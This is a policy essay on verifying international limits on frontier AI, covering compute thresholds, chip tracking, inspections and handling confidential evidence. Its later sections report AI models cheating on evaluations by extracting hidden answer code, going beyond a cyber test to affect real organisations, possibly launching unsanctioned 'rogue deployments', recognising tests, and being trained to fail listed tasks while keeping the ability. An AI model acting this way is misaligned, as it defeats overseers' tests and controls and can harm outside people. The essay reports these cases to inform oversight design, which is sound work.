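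These figures are partly a matter of judgment. Physics determines the amount only for a given design, so the experts had to assume a design, a level of skill, and an amount of metal the builders would waste. They had in mind a state making its first bomb. Inspectors can use the result without revisiting those assumptions.

The word "timely" also had to be defined in numbers. The experts estimated how long a state would take to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb, and the IAEA based its detection goals on those estimates. Inspectors aim to notice a missing significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium. These goals largely determine how often inspectors visit.

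Measurement error limits what material accounts can detect. If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the error could reach 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not show whether someone had taken enough for a bomb. At such plants the IAEA also relies on seals, cameras and process monitoring.

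Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has acknowledged that 4 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. In the mid-1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the quantities to about an eighth. Defenders reply that the figures allow for material wasted in production and assume an inexperienced bomb-maker. That defense has probably weakened as knowledge of bomb design has spread. But a 1-kilogram limit for plutonium would require far more inspection, and the plant's 80 kilograms of measurement error would equal eighty significant quantities.

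SAGSI is a scientific panel inside the agency it advises. The Director General appoints its members, and its advice normally stays within the organisation, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much a number depends on physics and how much on the inspection budget. A separate panel that published its reasoning would make this clearer.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) explains that governments were not yet certain enough to commit to specific measures, so they committed to researching them. They agreed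 to limits on CFCs two years later, in the Montreal Protocol.

Nobody can trace damage to the ozone layer back to one country's factories, so the Montreal Protocol counts tonnes of each chemical instead. It weights each tonne by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A tonne of halon-1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. A country's consumption is what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports.

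Under the Montreal Protocol, three expert panels supply the evidence for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. One assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and the third, the technology panel, the substitutes for each chemical and their cost. The parties must use the panels' reports to review the limits at least every four years. Governments do not approve those reports line by line. The technology panel also reports every year and advises on exemption requests, so its role is more practical than any the IPCC has.

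The parties can then use what the Protocol calls an adjustment. A proposal has to circulate at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. They have never needed to vote. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the official notice and binds every party without ratification, so a government that objects can only leave the Protocol.

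The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990, the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The parties can use this procedure only for chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016, the parties adopted an amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and contribute to global warming, and it came into force in 2019.

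Checks on compliance start with each country's annual report. An Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each UN region, considers cases brought by another party, the secretariat or the country itself. It works with the country to find a solution and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty. In 1995, Russia admitted that it would miss the CFC deadline. The parties supported international funding for its phase-out and restricted its exports, and Russia ended production in 2000. A separate fund pays developing countries' costs, so a country that admits a problem can receive money.

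The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, and its reporting system failed to reveal a serious violation. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A study the following year traced roughly half of the rise, or somewhat more, to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists caught the violation because CFC-11 escapes into air that anyone can sample, but an AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

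The parties to the Montreal Protocol also had time to adjust their limits. A tonne of CFC-11 does as much damage today as it did in 1987, so each adjustment made the rules stricter. An AI agency would have to lower a compute threshold regularly just to keep it equally strict, because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Finke sees the same difference in speed and would therefore set limits at the start and let governments work out later when to relax them.

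### What could an AI agency count?

Suppose trials show that untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory procedure far more often with help from certain models. The panel could publish that finding, but inspectors would still need something they could measure in every model, preferably before training ends. The institutes would look for a quantity that separates models that provide this help from those that do not.

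Training compute is the usual measure for setting a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes another in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026): pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. It applies to the model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for successful answers and actions. Perplexity is the same measurement in another form. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each limit until their ability to monitor AI reaches a stated milestone.

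Loss tracks a model's capabilities more closely than compute does, because a better algorithm lowers loss even if compute stays the same. But loss doesn't capture the capabilities a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

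Companies also measure loss differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does. Each piece is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than they were. An agency could solve this by measuring loss per character on its own secret text, but that would not solve the problem of reinforcement learning.

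In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable, perhaps at 15 percent. In their example, a company starts at 64 percent. Each developer would disclose its share, and an independent auditor would check the figure. Unlike a limit on single training runs, the cap would slow the work that makes algorithms more efficient. But the auditor would have to decide whether a given experiment was safety research or capability research, and companies would relabel capability research as safety research where they could.

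Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose tests for such a definition. Restricting the activity should slow progress even when companies rename their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify each project. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape. The same tests can be applied to any AI indicator. Experts can agree on how much compute was used by adding up operations, but restricting compute does less and less to limit what models can do.

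### How much margin does a compute threshold need?

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a compute threshold goes out of date. Suppose a dangerous capability takes C operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After T years it will be C/g^T. If governments review the threshold every T years, they have to set it at C/g^T from the start so that it still covers the capability on the last day before the review. The safety margin, today's requirement divided by the threshold, is therefore g^T.

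Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that g is about 6. (They are not the team that proposed a Commission on Frontier AI.) They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained by the same method, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could therefore reach the same capability each year with less compute, by a factor of e to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

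The estimate is rough. Ho, Denain and colleagues had enough data on only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The Llama 2 models gave a yearly factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full uncertainty range was 1 to 50. A slightly different method, which followed the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, gave about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. The margins below show how much the choice of estimate matters.

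| Time between reviews | Margin if g = 4 | Margin if g = 6 | Margin if g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| One year | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Two years | 16 | 36 | 400 |
| Four years | 256 | 1,296 | 160,000 |
| Six years | about 4,100 | about 47,000 | 64 million |

If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and g is 6, a threshold with a yearly review should be about 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP. With a review every six years, roughly the IPCC's pace, it would have to be about 2×10²¹ FLOP, which is what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. No government would agree to inspect everyone who trains a model with that much compute.

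Frequent reviews also make the uncertainty about g less important. With a monthly review, the margin is less than 1.3 whether g is 4 or 20, so the panel could be badly wrong about g without doing much harm before the next correction. With a review every six years, the same difference in g changes the margin by a factor of more than 10,000.

These calculations assume that g stays constant, which it may not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best models' capability growth to April 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) found that since early 2026 the logarithm of perplexity at OpenAI had fallen about seven times as fast as between 2022 and 2025. Greater compute could explain part of that change. Radar Digital reports that capability scores have not accelerated to match, and researchers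 disagree about why. Even so, a panel that had fixed g in 2025 would now have good reason to review it.

The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new technique cuts the compute needed by a tenth at 10²⁰ FLOP but by three quarters at 10²⁵. Ho, Denain and colleagues lacked the data to test for this, so they assumed a single rate at every scale. If gains are smaller in small runs, the very large margins in the table are too cautious, because dangerous capabilities would not reach GPT-2-sized runs that soon. The one-year margin would change much less.

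### What Anthropic's disclosure does to compute as an indicator

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He disclosed that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual figure in 2024, would not have covered these models.

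According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, the subject of the UN panel's September brief, outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

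Another weakness, if that belief is correct, is that the same threshold is more lenient towards developers who get more capability from each operation. An agency could try to correct for this by weighting each developer's compute by its efficiency, as the ozone treaty weights chemicals by their ozone-depleting potential. But AI companies differ in efficiency and keep it secret, whereas a chemical's ozone-depleting potential is the same in every factory and scientists publish it. A company would also have a strong incentive to understate its efficiency.

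David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs because it is a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ he associates with leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A panel with access to company records could settle how much compute the leading models use, but whether the extra safety justifies the burden on smaller developers is for governments to decide. The margin formula can help a little by estimating how long a threshold will work. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOPs today and g is 6, a threshold of 10²⁵ will catch it for about fifteen months.

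The disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models but not all. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Another user replied that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶, and that the important question is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The reply is right about the evidence, but it should reassure an agency only a little, because today's most dangerous capability will probably need less compute next year.

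Compute is therefore becoming less useful as a direct limit on danger, but it still works as a screen for deciding which models to test. Almost every company, university and hobbyist that trains models uses far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold at that level lets an agency leave them alone while it tests the models above it. Flagging a harmless model also does less damage under a screen, because the agency tests the model instead of banning it.

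### From the threshold to a verdict

An inspection procedure needs a timeliness goal as well as a threshold. For AI, that goal would depend on the length of a training run, just as the nuclear goal depends on the time a state needs to make bomb parts. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing a realistic 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Inspectors would have to check the site at least monthly, as the IAEA aims to do with separated plutonium, or monitor it continuously.

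Lower thresholds bring smaller sites within the rule. On the same assumption, 10,000 chips could do 10²⁵ in a month, and 1,000 chips could do 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a control stops working. They conclude that states can mostly detect undeclared sites down to about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Four of the eight proposals they compare ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The lowest limit would be safer if it could be enforced, but a site too small to find could exceed it within a month.

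The rule must also state which operations count. A developer can improve a finished model through reinforcement learning, or train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the smaller model's training run does not include the compute used for the larger one. If the agency counted only the final run, a company could stay below almost any threshold by distilling a model it had already trained.

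Once the rule is clear, most verdicts should be simple. A company that reports 10.3×10²⁴ FLOP against a limit of 10×10²⁴ has probably made a planning error, and a body like the ozone treaty's Implementation Committee could agree on a remedy. If a government hides a data centre, however, inspectors should report it to the agency's board, as the IAEA's inspectors do. If both cases followed the same procedure, companies would have little reason to admit small mistakes.

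### Revising the limit in time

Governments could agree once on a formula that lowers the threshold every month by the panel's latest estimate of g. The threshold would then keep falling even when they could not agree on anything else. But errors in the estimate would build up. If the formula used a g of 6 and the true value was 20, the threshold would be about three times too high after a year and eleven times too high after two. Linking the threshold automatically to the panel's estimate would also give developers a reason to lobby the panel.

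An annual vote on the panel's advice would keep the decision with governments, but it would be slower than the formula. The ozone procedure takes at least a year from proposal to effect. If an AI agency voted every year on that timetable, the evidence behind a limit would be two years old by the time the next limit replaced it. With g at 6, the margin would have to be 36. Governments could shorten the delay by making the panel's recommendation take effect after, say, thirty days unless the board voted against it. A government that wanted a higher threshold would then need a majority for it, and could not get its way by delaying the vote.

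The European Union already uses a version of this reversed vote. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. The European Commission can change that figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the governments in the Council object, normally within three months. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a particular model, even one below the threshold. The alert gives the panel a direct legal route to the regulator, although the Commission does not have to act on it.

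Neither a formula nor a yearly vote would help much if the technology changed suddenly. The head of the agency could therefore have the power to lower a threshold for a short fixed period, like the 30-day emergency power in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The lower threshold should lapse unless the board confirms it, or governments will suspect that every emergency limit will become permanent.

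Letting statistics trigger such a measure automatically would be risky. In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. The method is accurate enough to justify calling an urgent panel meeting, but not stopping a company's training run.

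The best arrangement is probably to have a formula lower the threshold each month by default, let the board correct it once a year on the panel's advice, and keep the emergency power for surprises. Even this would work only for a while. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ and falls sixfold a year reaches 10²⁵ after about fifteen months and 10²⁴ after about two and a half years, when a thousand chips could exceed it in a month. A site of that size has much the same visible cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips from the factory would hold up better than searching for hidden sites, but it would not find chips that someone hid before the tracking began.

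Limits may also need to rise if researchers learn to make more capable models safe. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide this, but expects governments to disagree with it over which dangers matter most and how cautious to be. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This keeps scientists from dictating to governments, but it gives a country that wants the limits to disappear a reason to reject every proposal.

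### Limiting capabilities directly

A threshold could instead be based on what a model can do. Finke's examples include a model that can copy itself without human help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of the intellectual work that people do today. Such a limit would not need a safety margin for better algorithms, because a model that can break into a power company's network exceeds the limit whether its developer used 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ operations. It would also cover gains from reinforcement learning and distillation.

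The main disadvantage is that a model's abilities, unlike compute, cannot be known in advance, and by the time testers examine them someone may already have stolen or misused the model. Tests at intervals during training, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, would reduce this problem but not remove it, since developers can add abilities after training by giving the model better tools or instructions.

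Tests also become less useful as models improve, as the UN panel found. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. If the best test available in March no longer distinguishes between the leading models in September, an agency has to replace the test as often as it would have had to lower a compute threshold. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that developers could not exploit. A company could train its model to fail the listed tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

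According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's proposal would combine measurements of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new systems AI already does. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. A combination of measurements would be harder to exploit than any single number, but governments could more easily argue over the result. If a model scored high on ability and low on evasion, for example, the agency would need a rule for combining the two scores, and that rule would involve a judgment about acceptable risk.

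An agency could use training compute to decide which models to test, and their capabilities to decide what developers may do with them. Every developer planning a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP would notify the agency, and the institutes would test the model during and after training. The board would set the level of capability at which a developer had to stop or add safeguards. An error in the compute figure would then matter less, because it would affect only which models got tested. The agency would still need a way to examine dangerous models below the compute threshold, such as an alert from the panel like the one in the EU's law. The panel would need access to enough unpublished evidence to know when to send an alert.

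## What could inspectors check, and what could the scientists learn from it?

An agency can enforce a rule only if its inspectors can tell when someone breaks it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, following new ones from the factory, and making sure chips in monitored buildings stay within the rules. They compared eight published proposals and found that most of their detail is about the monitored buildings. Seven of the eight would put inspectors in data centres, for example, but only three would send them into chip factories.

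Two other reviews assess how soon the methods could work. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concluded that most methods need years of research and development, but that physical access to data centres can often replace the missing technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General and is separate from the 40-member AI panel, was somewhat more hopeful. Its *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concluded that some things can be verified now or soon, including the amount and location of computing power and whether a developer followed its own safety procedures. The grades below draw on all three reviews.

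| What inspectors would check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in declared data centres | Ready, if inspectors can enter | Says nothing about other sites |
| Undeclared data centres | Ready for sites of about 10,000 chips or more | Small or deliberately hidden sites |
| Newly made chips | Feasible, but no international system exists | Older chips and smuggling |
| Whether chips are switched off | Ready, if inspectors can enter | The owner loses the use of the chips |
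| Whether running chips are training a large model | Mostly years away | Secrecy between rivals; training spread over many sites |
| What a model can do | Partly ready | Tests can miss or misstate abilities |
| What staff know | Ready | Fear of punishment; small secret projects |

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would count the chips at a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely, by having a server send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and servers in several places can narrow this down. But the chip signs each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Chips would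 probably need better protection against tampering before a government relied on this method.

Undeclared sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of the smallest detectable site rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

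A power company can see a load of 10 megawatts that runs day and night, but electricity records do not solve the problem. Several hundred data centres are that size, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, whereas they could use satellites without anyone's permission.

Sales records and company documents make it easier to trace chips to their owners than to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but located only 15 percent of them in specific buildings. They expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after more work. If all were H100s working together, they could perform about 10²⁷ operations in a month. A single hidden site of that size is very unlikely,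 but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Three firms make the special memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for such chips infeasible at present, and note that governments could halt production at any factory they could not monitor. But the two researchers assess only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty.

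### Telling training from other uses

Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip is switched off, but it is much harder for them to work out what a running chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

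Larger sites are easier to find, but inspectors would have to account for a larger share of their work. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP in a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP over that year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the site's work. At a site with 10,000 H100s, they would have to account for about 92 percent.

Inspectors could check the register by repeating part of a declared job and comparing the results. A developer would not want to give its code to a rival's inspectors, so both sides would need a data centre they trusted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart also want work on trusted sites to start early, because the sites would take years to develop.

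Measurements taken outside the chip, such as power use and network traffic, would reveal fewer secrets, but they cannot show what is being computed. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings could reliably identify a job if a state was trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips must exchange enormous updates to the model's weights, whereas a model answering questions sends out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside could therefore serve users but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

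Reinforcement learning would make that method less reliable, since much of this stage consists of the model generating answers, as it does for users. Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining and accepted that agreements might later have to cover other stages. Leaving out those stages matters more now than it did in 2024.

Special hardware could eventually do more. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, compares the chip's memory with the declared job, and has a casing that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The Scientific Advisory Board found that experts disagreed widely about using such hardware for checks between states. The most optimistic expected it to reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars,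 while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

A new agency should therefore plan to do without such hardware at first. The Board suggests starting with reports. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and its cloud provider would check the notification before supplying the chips. This would catch careless companies and some dishonest ones, but not a state with its own data centres.

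### Observing a capability evaluation

Inspectors observing a test need to know that they have the real model, that neither side can steal from the other, and that the test works. Confidential computing, a feature of the most recent AI chips, helps with the first two. Both sides approve the code, which then runs in a sealed environment that hides the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the inspectors. The Scientific Advisory Board warns that confidential computing may not be secure against a well-resourced state, as do Scher and Thiergart.

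A test run on secure hardware can still be uninformative. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators scored cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Counting this as a failure may underrate a model that is good at getting around restrictions, while counting it as a success will overrate its skill at the task itself. Two inspectorates with different rules for scoring cheating could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model from identical data.

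Developers are also unsure how much their own tests reveal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, the possibility that the company's models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes and recognise tests more often than it believes. Visiting inspectors would know the models even less well than the developers do.

Some tests are themselves dangerous. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. An international agency would need properly isolated facilities before it ran or supervised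 similar tests.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, from how a company develops its models to how many chips a factory makes. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include whistleblower protection.

Employees can reveal activity that satellites cannot detect. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it. Israel imprisoned him for 18 years. A treaty could promise whistleblowers protection, but staff on a secret state project might reasonably doubt that their government would honour it. A small project also has fewer people who know enough to report a violation, so whistleblowing becomes less effective at the same project size as satellite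 surveillance does.

### What evaluators have done inside companies

No international inspectorate has tried these methods on a rival power's data centres. The nearest equivalent is METR's work with AI companies, which take part voluntarily. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The evaluators did not think the agents could have made these deployments hard to stop.

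The pilot showed that outsiders could examine four competitors at once and publish a joint assessment without giving any of them the right to approve it. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An agency with a legal right of entry would have less need to be tactful.

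METR examined Anthropic in more depth later in the year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

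Preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover problems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case while collecting records for METR, in a set of records the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. Companies preparing declarations for an agency would have to search their records in a similar way.

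### How nuclear and chemical inspectors protect secrets

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1971 forbids the agency to publish what it learns from inspections or pass it to other governments. The agency may give its Board specific information about a country, but only as far as safeguards work requires. It can publish summary figures for nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. A government can keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may examine it but not take it away. Under the Additional Protocol's "managed access", the host may limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or knowledge useful for making weapons.

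Each year, the IAEA publishes a statement of its conclusions, which groups countries by the kind of agreement they have. Governments also receive a fuller report that is not public. Details about a particular country usually come out only when a problem reaches the Board. The director general's reports on Iran, for example, often reach journalists on the day governments receive them.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may be a better model for AI because it inspects private chemical companies with valuable trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, under which it carries out these inspections, has an annex on confidentiality. The OPCW classifies sensitive information at three levels, and its staff sign secrecy agreements. If an employee commits a serious breach, the director-general can waive that person's legal immunity. A separate commission settles confidentiality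 disputes between member states and the organisation.

During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn what else is in a sample. An AI test could likewise report only whether a model exceeded a set level of ability. The OPCW publishes totals, such as the number of inspections, in its annual report and gives more detailed verification data only to governments.

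Neither organisation's rules are meant to supply a scientific panel with evidence. In nuclear safeguards this does little harm, because scientists do not need inspection files to understand plutonium. But files at AI companies contain much of the science that an AI panel is supposed to assess.

### What private evidence changed in METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material since 2025, beginning with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had an unredacted report for *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August report using the internal version.

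Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel that had read only the public version would probably have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, so readers who could not see the examples still learned that the reviewers had changed their view.

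Private evidence also changed the assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In August, the company told the public that the increase was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

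### Four ways to inform the panel

An agency could publish aggregate statistics, as the IAEA and OPCW do. An average figure for research acceleration across several companies would have informed the public better than the words "not yet". But totals can reveal individual figures when there are few contributors. If the agency published the number of large training runs worldwide, the United States or China could subtract its own and get a good estimate of the other's. Rates that describe the technology would be safer, such as the share of tests in which models recognised that they were being evaluated. Even so, a rate would not have shown Jurkovic and colleagues what was wrong with Anthropic's monitoring, because they needed the examples to see it.

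A small group of panel members with security clearance could read such examples, but everyone else would have to trust them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the assessment behind the November review, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other scientists might have read it differently.

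In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. Publishing it would let companies learn from each other's safety methods and let outside scientists take part. Those scientists could also judge the evaluators, since it is hard to tell from a verdict alone how careful an investigator was.

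Using a cleared group also means deciding who grants clearance. The United States and China might each refuse to clear panel members from the other. Poorer countries could have nobody in the group, even though the UN panel has warned that they may be unable to inspect or audit the AI systems they depend on (The Next Web, 2026).

Delayed release would work best for commercial secrets. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and such information loses value as competitors catch up. The agency could release it after a year unless the developer showed that it was still sensitive. The agency could also release details of a security weakness once the company had fixed it. However, compute thresholds soon go out of date, so a panel advising on one would need newer evidence. Old files would mainly help scientists check whether the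 panel had been right.

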